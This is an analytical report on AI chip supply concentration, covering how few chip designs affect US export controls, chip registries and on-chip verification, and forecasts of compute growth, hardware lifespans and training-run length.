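Jalapeño is mainly used for inference, but TPUs and Trainium are not. Anthropic's spending supports this. Serving customers took at most 27% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026, and free access to Claude took at most another 7%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use. If Trainium provided more than about a third of Anthropic's computing, which seems likely, some of it must have been used for those purposes.

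Inference chips can still affect training indirectly. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. If Jalapeño and AMD's chips took over the inference, OpenAI could use its NVIDIA chips almost entirely for research and training. NVIDIA's share of OpenAI's chips would fall by about half, but OpenAI would rely on NVIDIA for training as much as before.

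OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek all seem to have moved inference to other chips more readily than training. Training's lower tolerance for failed chips probably explains this better than supply does, since a shortage of NVIDIA chips affects both kinds of work. When a server running a finished model fails, other servers can take over its requests. A shortage gives developers a reason to look for other chips, but they trust only those with proven reliability for training.

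Developers that add chip families still rely on some of the same companies to develop and make the chips. Broadcom works on both Google's TPUs and Jalapeño, and TSMC also makes AMD's new MI455X. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic has discussed manufacturing its own chip with Samsung, which would give it a manufacturer other than TSMC.

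## What few chip designs mean for governing AI compute

AI chips are physical goods, so governments can regulate them more easily than software. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments could use computing power, or compute, to see who is developing advanced AI, direct resources toward beneficial projects and enforce rules. The researchers disagree among themselves about which policies are desirable.

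### Four properties of compute

The argument depends on four properties. Governments need concentrated chip design and concentrated manufacturing for different purposes, though Sastry and colleagues treat the two together.

| Property | Reason | Are few designs needed? | Are few factories needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large training runs fill big data centers and use a lot of power | No | No |
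| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it | No | Yes, to keep chips from a whole country |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed | Helpful | Helpful |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies design and make the chips | Only for controls that work through designers | Yes |

A large data center is visible whatever chips it contains. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But most large data centers hold mainly general-purpose computers, so a satellite image alone can't show that a company is training AI models.

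Compute is excludable because a chip is in one place and can do only a limited amount of work at a time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can make another. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. The owner of a chip can disconnect a user, but to keep chips from a whole country, a government also needs to stop other manufacturers from supplying them, which is easier when there are few advanced factories.

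Sastry and colleagues cite TSMC and the Dutch company ASML as examples of concentration in the chip supply chain. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC relies on. Sastry and colleagues also put NVIDIA's share of data-center GPU design at over 90%, but that figure leaves out chips that companies design for their own use. The case for governing compute through manufacturers is therefore stronger than the case for doing so through a single designer.

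### Total processing performance

US export rules restrict chips mainly by their specifications, so they apply to any designer's products. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these rules. Its first attempt, in October 2022, used a measure based on trillions of operations per second, but a commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with total processing performance (TPP):

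TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. That is 4% above the threshold of 4,800. The older V100 has a TPP of 125 × 16 = 2,000.

Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable, because chips usually work twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a TPP of 15,832. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the exporter has to use the highest figure. The higher speeds that designers advertise for matrices with a fixed pattern of zeros do not count.

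At 16 bits, Google's TPU v5p has a TPP of 459 × 16 = 7,344, or 0.46 of the H100's.

### Chips made to fit the rules

The 2022 rule applied to chips that reached 4,800 on the earlier measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. NVIDIA then made the A800 for China, with the A100's arithmetic speed but slower links. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

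| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | NVLink speed | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The slower links did not make the H800 useless for training, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

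In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from its test for which chips need an export license and added performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimeters. It brings smaller chips under the rules if they have a lot of computing power for their size. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses because they had the same TPP as the chips they were based on.

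NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below another of the new rule's thresholds, 2,400. Its arithmetic speed was 15% of the H100's, but its memory was faster. The H20 needed about 37 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak speed, compared with 295 for the H100. It was therefore much better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the US government began requiring an export license for the H20 too.

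The government loosened its policy in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider exports to China case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for NVIDIA's H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, so both qualify. NVIDIA's B200 has a TPP of at least 36,000, so it does not.

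The exporter must show that US customers will not wait longer for their chips. It can ship at most half as much of the product to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export.

Having only a few chip designs makes such rules easier to write, because officials can check a threshold against a handful of important products. It also makes it easier for a designer to respond. NVIDIA sells enough chips to spread the cost of a special version over many units, and each such version gives officials another design to assess. The H20 also shows why a single number is a weak basis for control, since a chip with a low TPP can have very fast memory.

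### US law in December 2026

Companies can use chips without buying them by renting computing power from a data center abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted such rentals since November 19, 2026.

Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as an aggregate TPP (the sum of the individual chips' TPPs) of more than 12 million, at one data center or across linked ones.

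The threshold corresponds to these numbers of chips:

- H100 or H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758
- TPU v5p: 12,000,000 ÷ 7,344 ≈ 1,634
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) likewise puts the rule's threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. At 41% utilization, 758 H100s could train GPT-3 in 12 days but would need nearly four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. The threshold is therefore far below the size of a frontier training cluster.

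The rule also applies if a data center starts providing this much computing power after receiving the chips. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, is exempt.

Exporters also need licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced.

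The bureau's authority to regulate rentals may be open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it has not become law.

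Congress may soon settle part of the question in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that on December 3 the last of the responsible lawmakers agreed to include three chip bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions on remote access.
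- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. US officials would first negotiate with allies, and the government would then apply the controls to foreign companies.

None of the three bills was law as of December 4, and lawmakers have changed them since they were introduced. The original AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licenses (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current version would let them do so with US permission.

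### Counting and registering chips

Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced AI chips. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique identifier, and chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then compare the records with the chips each owner holds. It is still unclear how to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea is to identify chips by the tiny physical differences between them.

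A registry needs a reliable count of new chips, and having few factories helps most with this count. Building a secret factory for advanced chips would be extremely difficult. An existing factory might underreport its output, but inspectors could compare its reports with its purchases of materials or install counters on its machines.

US law already requires a small part of such a registry. Exporters that use the exemption for US-owned companies in the five countries must file monthly reports listing the buyer and its ultimate parent, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials can work out from a report of 1,000 H200s that the shipment adds about 15.8 million TPP. But the reports cover only certain exports and don't track individual chips through later sales.

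A registry of sales would also miss the chips that a company such as Google designs and keeps for itself. Starting the registry with the factory's output would include them.

Sastry and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies identify their customers and report very large uses of compute, to show who is using rented chips. These records would be commercially and strategically sensitive, so thieves or spies would have reason to steal them, and a government could misuse them. The researchers recommend leaving out small users and consumer chips, which would protect most people's privacy and still cover the clusters that can train frontier models.

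### Functions built into chips

A chip could also report its own location or limit how its owner uses it. NVIDIA already offers a limited version of location reporting in its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program that customers install on their servers to send data about the chips to a service run by NVIDIA. The program can also use cryptography to confirm that a Blackwell or Rubin chip is genuine, but it can't do this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

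NVIDIA has developed a way to estimate a chip's location from network delays, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the message and the reply have traveled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. Replies to several servers can narrow the area.

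On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool at cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small fraction of the total, since NVIDIA shipped about a million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 alone. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

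James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in 2025, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor an accelerator's activity and check it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The design and software would be open so that rival companies or countries could inspect them. The parties could update the rules later. A developer could then prove that it had followed a rule without revealing its model or data.

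Suppose the rule limits a training run to 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer uses 16,384 H100s, each chip will have performed only about 6 × 10²¹ operations when the run reaches the limit. A single guarantee processor's count therefore doesn't show how large the whole run is. The processors would have to identify which chips are working together and combine their counts securely.

Having only a few chip designs would make such a system much easier to introduce. A guarantee processor needs access to the accelerator's memory and links, which differ between chip families, so each family would need its own version. At mid-2026 shares, two versions, one for NVIDIA's chips and one for Google's, could cover 88% of new computing power. But a new chip takes two to three years to develop, and the chips already in data centers would not have a guarantee processor. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can be used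 on some of those chips, but it provides weaker guarantees.

### Ten designers and one foundry

OpenAI has designed its own chip and Anthropic is hiring a team to design one, so the number of designers may grow. Suppose ten companies each supply 10% of the world's AI computing power, and TSMC makes all their chips. The table compares this case with the second quarter of 2026.

| | April–June 2026 | Ten equal designers |
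|---|---|---|
| Designers needed to cover 80% of computing power | 2 | 8 |
| Largest share that a flaw in one designer's chips could affect | 62.5% | 10% |
| Main foundry for advanced AI chips | TSMC | TSMC |

Rules based on specifications would still work, but officials would have more specifications to compare. TPP is easy to calculate for a chip with ordinary matrix units but harder for unusual designs, such as programmable chips, which have no fixed arithmetic speed. Ten designers would also disagree more about what a fair threshold should measure, because their chips would have different strengths in arithmetic, memory and links.

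A registry would change less, since TSMC would know how many wafers it had made for each customer. Some chips on each wafer are defective, so the companies that package the chips could give a more exact count of working chips. Functions built into chips would change most, because governments would have to persuade or require ten companies to build them, and check ten different versions.

The US government already uses foundries to control chip designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless they have evidence otherwise. Since November 2026, they also need a license to ship such a chip to any destination if its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". If there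 were ten designers, TSMC would have to check ten customers instead of a few, but each designer would still need TSMC to make its chips.

If some of the ten moved to Samsung or Intel, governments would have to work with two or three manufacturers. All of them would still depend on ASML for EUV machines.

### Objections to relying on concentration

Governing through a few companies gives those companies influence over the result. NVIDIA decides which customers must install Fleet Intelligence, and it announced the new requirement without specifying penalties or a timetable. It has also opposed controls. Eastland reports that in 2025 NVIDIA led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a different chip bill from the defense package. NVIDIA announced its latest measures just before congressional hearings on its export compliance, so they may reflect political pressure more than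 its own preferences.

A law such as the Chip Security Act would reduce this dependence by making location checks compulsory. More chip designers would not remove the dependence, because governments would still rely on TSMC. But TSMC's role in a registry would be simpler than NVIDIA's in location checks, since TSMC would only have to report what it had made and for whom.

One flaw could also affect most of the world's AI chips. Suppose each designer's version of a new function has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. If one company designed all the chips, there would be a 5% chance that every chip had the flaw. If ten designers each supplied 10% of computing power, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one flawed version (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but each flawed version would affect only that designer's share. The expected share of flawed chips is 5% in both cases, but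 having more designers makes widespread failures less likely and small ones more likely.

The damage a flaw could do depends on the function. A faulty location report might send inspectors to the wrong place, while a faulty remote off switch could stop hospitals' and companies' AI systems at once. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no remote off switch or built-in physical trackers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Governments could limit the risk by starting with functions that only report information. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the mechanisms in the proposed laws "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", which is a good reason to test the mechanisms but not to rule them out.

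Controls can also weaken competition. Adding a required function to a chip is another fixed cost, which is hardest for companies that sell few chips to cover. Governments could reduce that cost by paying for shared, open designs that small companies can use. The licensing rule for foundries is another obstacle. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", so they face immediate disruption unless they already have "approved" status. Governments don't need to protect NVIDIA's position to keep control, because export rules and registries can work through foundries however many designers there are.

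The hardest objection to answer is that controls encourage China to build a separate supply chain. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares chips with satellites. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. The article describes the same pattern at Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

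The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this risk in 2023 and replied that it had aimed its controls at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make. This argument is reasonable for EUV machines, which are much harder to replace than satellite parts. It has become weaker for chips as Huawei has grown.

The Chinese government has also contributed to that growth by urging companies to use domestic chips, so looser US controls may not reverse it. The United States made H200 exports to China possible, with conditions, in January 2026, but by November NVIDIA had stopped selling the chip there. Further loosening would achieve little if Chinese buyers or their government rejected the chip, but it might achieve more if the US conditions were too strict.

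A separate supply chain would also reduce what governments can learn from TSMC. If TSMC made every chip except Huawei's, its records would have covered about 97% of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the third quarter of 2025. That share will fall if Huawei's output grows faster than that of the other four.

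## What few chip designs mean for forecasting AI compute

Forecasts of AI progress often start from computing power, because it limits the size of the models developers can train. Meta, for example, chose a parameter count for Llama 3.1 405B that was roughly optimal for its compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Forecasters use hardware data to estimate how much computing power past models used, how much companies will have and how long a chip will stay in use.

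### Estimating a past run

Meta disclosed both its training budget and the 30.84 million H100-hours the run took, so the training-compute formula can be checked against a known answer. If every chip had worked at its peak 16-bit speed throughout, the run would have performed:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Meta's budget is 35% of that, which is the implied utilization. Meta reported 38–43%. Part of the gap comes from the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, which leaves out the transformer's attention step. In its speed-test instructions for this model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the rule gives. Using that count raises the implied utilization to about 38%. The chip-hours probably also include time lost to failures and restarts.

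An outsider who knew the chip and the chip-hours but not the compute budget could have assumed the usual utilization of 30–50% and estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the true figure.

The error can be much larger if the outsider doesn't know which chip was used. The table shows the result for the same number of chip-hours at 35% utilization.

| Assumed chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Estimated training compute |
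|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| TPU v5p, 16-bit | 459 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Mistaking the H100s for TPU v5ps would make the compute estimate too low by a factor of 2.2. Uncertainty about utilization matters less, since assuming 50% instead of 30% raises the estimate by a factor of only 1.7.

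Having few chip designs makes it easier for a forecaster to work out which chip trained a model. A forecaster can be fairly sure that a Gemini model trained on TPUs, and the publication date narrows down the generation. Anthropic's models are harder because the company uses chips from four families. A wrong guess can affect several estimates at once, since developers often train more than one model on the same cluster.

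### From chip sales to a growth rate

Epoch AI projects the supply of computing power from chip sales. For NVIDIA, it uses the company's reported revenue to estimate how many chips of each design were sold. For TPUs, it relies on the finances of Google's partner Broadcom. It then converts each quarter's chips into H100-equivalents, adds them up and fits a constant growth rate to the quarterly totals. Epoch AI says most of its estimates for individual chips have a 90% range that spans a factor of about two.

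A growth rate can also be stated as a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln (growth factor per year)

Epoch AI published two such estimates in 2026.

| Published | Sales covered | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Since 2022 | 3.3× (90% range 2.7–4.1×) | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

The estimates differ mainly because the January estimate includes 2023, when NVIDIA was rapidly increasing H100 production. According to Epoch AI's sales table, companies bought about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, nearly six times as many. Sales of the H100 and H200 alone rose from about 32,000 to 422,000.

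Growth had already slowed in the data behind the January estimate. Sales rose from about 925,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 to roughly 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, growing about 2.6-fold a year. So the longer doubling time published in October is not evidence of a sudden slowdown in 2026.

The sales data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, which may also have raised the January estimate. The three designers supplied 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI expects little effect because they accounted for less than 10% of production at that point, but that figure covers all the computing power sold up to then, while the trend uses quarterly sales. If their share was also 25% in 2022 and 2023, including their sales from those years would lower estimated growth from 3.3 to about 2.9 times a year. Their share was probably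 smaller then, so the correction would be smaller too.

A long forecast depends heavily on which of the two rates it uses. Over three years, quarterly sales would grow 36-fold at the January rate and 16-fold at the October rate. The October rate is the better starting point, since it covers all five designers and leaves out the H100's first year.

It could still prove too low. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had started shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter. Some evidence suggests that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect this pause between generations. In more recent figures, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

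### Total supply and the largest runs

A forecast of total chip supply doesn't directly give the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as chip sales have grown since 2024. Training compute can keep growing faster than chip sales for a while if developers use a larger share of the world's chips for each run, or use them for longer.

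Training Llama 3.1 405B took the equivalent of about 3,500 H100s running for a year. By mid-2024, companies had bought about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, so the run used about 0.1% of their yearly capacity. If that share doubled every year, it would reach about 6% in 2030. Total supply is therefore unlikely to stop the growth of the largest runs in the next few years, but a single developer could run short much sooner because it has only part of the total.

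Developers also need many chips that can work together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. The record for a single data center has grown faster since August 2024, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Such sites take about two years to build, which gives forecasters some warning of how much compute developers will have.

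### What product plans reveal

When a few products make up most of the market, a forecaster can learn a lot from their designers' plans. Epoch AI estimates that the computing speed a dollar buys has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

A forecaster could have predicted much of that jump from Blackwell's specifications, price and release date, but not by extending the trend of early 2024. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for about $48 billion of spending, while spending on the H100 and H200 had fallen from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion.

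Having only a few chip designs also makes it easier to estimate computing power from electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how this works for OpenAI, which reports its capacity in megawatts and mostly uses NVIDIA chips. Epoch AI assumes the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix NVIDIA sold, and divides the added power by the power each chip needs. By this method, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while its electrical capacity tripled each year.

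The conversion is less certain for a company with several chip families. The table uses each chip's rated power and Epoch AI's rough assumption that a data center draws twice as much power as its chips.

| Chip | Rated power | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 500 W | 0.67 | 0.67 million |
| H100 | 700 W | 1 | 0.71 million |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2.53 | 1.05 million |
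| TPU v7 | 960 W | 2.33 | 1.21 million |

A gigawatt of TPU v7s has 1.8 times the computing power of a gigawatt of Trainium2s. Anthropic uses both, so its future computing power is harder to estimate than OpenAI's when an announcement gives only gigawatts. OpenAI's is also becoming harder to estimate as it adds AMD's chips and its own.

### When one product slips

The same concentration makes forecasts vulnerable to problems with a single product. NVIDIA's B300 alone provided about 35% of the computing power companies bought in the third quarter of 2025. If NVIDIA had delivered half as many B300s, the total would have been about 17% lower.

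Suppose each designer has a 20% chance of delivering only half the computing power that a forecaster expects, independently of the others. The expected shortfall is 10% however many designers there are, but total supply varies more when a few designers hold most of the market. With ten equal designers, the standard deviation of total supply is about 6% of the forecast. With the market shares of mid-2026, it is about 14%, and if only NVIDIA fell short, supply would be 31% below the forecast.

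Most designers use TSMC and the same HBM makers, so one shortage could delay several chips at once. Because the delays would not be independent, adding designers would reduce the forecast error by less than this example suggests.

Making separate forecasts for an on-time launch and a delayed one is more useful than averaging many published forecasts. Averaging can't remove this risk, because most published forecasts use the same sales estimates and expect the same products.

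### When the H100 should leave the frontier

The five newer chip designs that had dropped out of frontier training by March 2025 had a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years. The H100 first appears in Epoch AI's sales data in the third quarter of 2022. Counting from the middle of that quarter gives these dates for the last frontier model trained on it:

| Lifespan | Length | Last frontier model on the H100 |
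|---|---|---|
| Shortest of the five | 2.3 years | December 2024 |
| Median | 3.9 years | July 2026 |
| Longest of the five | 4.5 years | February 2027 |

NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, and counting from then would move each date about five months earlier.

Developers have disclosed too little about their 2026 models to test this prediction well. OpenAI's use of GB200 systems for GPT-5.3-Codex is consistent with leading developers moving on from the H100, but one model isn't enough evidence that all of them had.

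The collapse in H100 sales shows that companies stopped buying the chip, but they may still train on it. The Colossus 1 data center already had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, before Blackwell chips appear in the sales data, so its owner must have built it mainly with chips of the H100's generation. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the data center's user, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic trains frontier models there.

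It is also too early to confirm that a design was retired in July. As of early December 2026, a design can count as retired under Epoch AI's seven-month rule only if its last frontier model came out before about May. If the last frontier model trained on the H100 came out in July, the chip would not count as retired until February 2027.

Five lifespans are a very small sample. If they were independent draws from one distribution, the true median would have a 94% chance (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵) of lying between the shortest and the longest, 2.3 and 4.5 years. The next design's lifespan would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside that range. The real uncertainty is larger, because the designs came from very few companies and their lifespans overlapped, so the same market changes affected several of them.

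The sample may also lean toward short lifespans, because Epoch AI left out designs that were still in use, and long-lived designs are more likely to be among them. A forecaster who needs a date for the H100 could reasonably use mid-2026, but should allow for an error of at least a year in either direction.

The date of a chip's last frontier training run has little effect on forecasts of total supply. Companies can use an H100 for smaller models or inference long after that date. And if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, sales from four years ago are only about 1/39 of today's.

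### Where H100-equivalents fail

H100-equivalents measure only peak 8-bit speed, so an H200 counts the same as an H100. But the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and reads it at 4.8 TB per second instead of 3.35, according to GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*. NVIDIA measured the H200 as up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100 when running one version of Llama 2.

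Differences in memory can decide how many servers a model needs. In 16-bit numbers, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, so one is enough to run the model. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, so the same version of the model needs two, even though each type of server counts as eight H100-equivalents.

The unit also leaves out the links between chips, so NVIDIA's H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower NVLink. The slower link hardly matters for work that fits on one chip, but it matters a great deal for tensor parallelism.

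Number formats cause a different kind of error. Google's TPU v4 has a peak of about 275 trillion operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, while the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A TPU v4 therefore counts as 0.14 H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speed, but has 0.28 of an H100's 16-bit speed. The 6,144 TPU v4s that Google used for PaLM would count as about 850 H100s by 8-bit speed and about 1,700 by 16-bit speed. The 16-bit figure is more useful for a training run in 16-bit numbers.

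For inference, there may be no single correct ratio for converting one type of chip into another, because the best chip can depend on how fast customers want answers. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates how fast a model can write an answer at a given cost per token, accounting for arithmetic, memory speed, network speed and network delays. A company can lower its cost per token by serving many users together, but each user then gets answers more slowly.

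Inference forecasts based on H100-equivalents can therefore be far off. Taking memory and the links between chips into account, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are still reasonable for comparing total supply from year to year, but forecasters should use 16-bit speed for older training runs and a separate measure for inference.

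### The limit on longer training runs

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects that training runs longer than about nine months won't be worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

A simple model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a developer wants to finish on a fixed date and has to choose its chips and methods at the start. If a run lasts L years, and chips and methods together improve at a rate of g a year, the value of the run is proportional to:

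L × e^(−gL)

The first part grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because a longer run must start earlier, with worse technology. The best length is 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that methods improve threefold a year and speed per dollar rises 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's own median, which has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

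The limit is soft. In this model, a 12-month run is only 6% worse than an 8.6-month run, although it uses 40% more chip time. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the assumption that they must choose all their hardware at the start.

On current trends, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If training runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, including chips in several data centers.

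Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves smoothly and doesn't expect sudden improvements to change its conclusion much, though they could matter more to an individual developer. When only a few chip families are suitable, a company that expects a much faster chip in six months has a good reason to keep its current training run short.

### How many years chips keep their value

Epoch AI's estimates of how long a data-center GPU lasts range from three years to more than nine, based on two sets of failure data. A 2017 study by Ostrouchov and colleagues followed 18,688 NVIDIA Titan GPUs and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. Meta had 268 GPU failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, which implies about nine years between failures for each GPU. Neither figure is a lifespan, because some of the GPUs could have gone back into service after a failure.

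A working chip can lose most of its value long before it breaks. A100s and H100s appear to have sold for about half their original price after two years, a fall of about 30% a year. At that rate, an H100 that cost $30,000 would be worth about $10,000 after three years and $5,000 after five.

Newer chips push prices down because they do more work per dollar. In late 2025, a GB300 offered about 2.3 times as much computing speed per dollar as a new H100. But an owner who already has H100s doesn't have to pay for them again. If electricity limits the owner, replacing them with B300s would provide only about 26% more computing power from the same supply. Old chips can therefore keep earning money while computing power is scarce, and lose value quickly if the shortage ends.

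The dispute over how long chips last has little effect on estimates of total computing power. When Epoch AI assumed an average life of three years instead of nine, its estimate for NVIDIA's chips at the end of 2024 fell from 4 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but the growth rate stayed at 2.3-fold a year.

How long a chip stays useful matters much more for forecasts of spending. A $30,000 chip costs its owner $10,000 a year if it is useful for three years and $5,000 if it is useful for six. Companies that expected six years and got three would have less money for new chips. Many could face this at once, because the H100's generation made up 77% of the computing power of NVIDIA's installed chips at the end of 2024.
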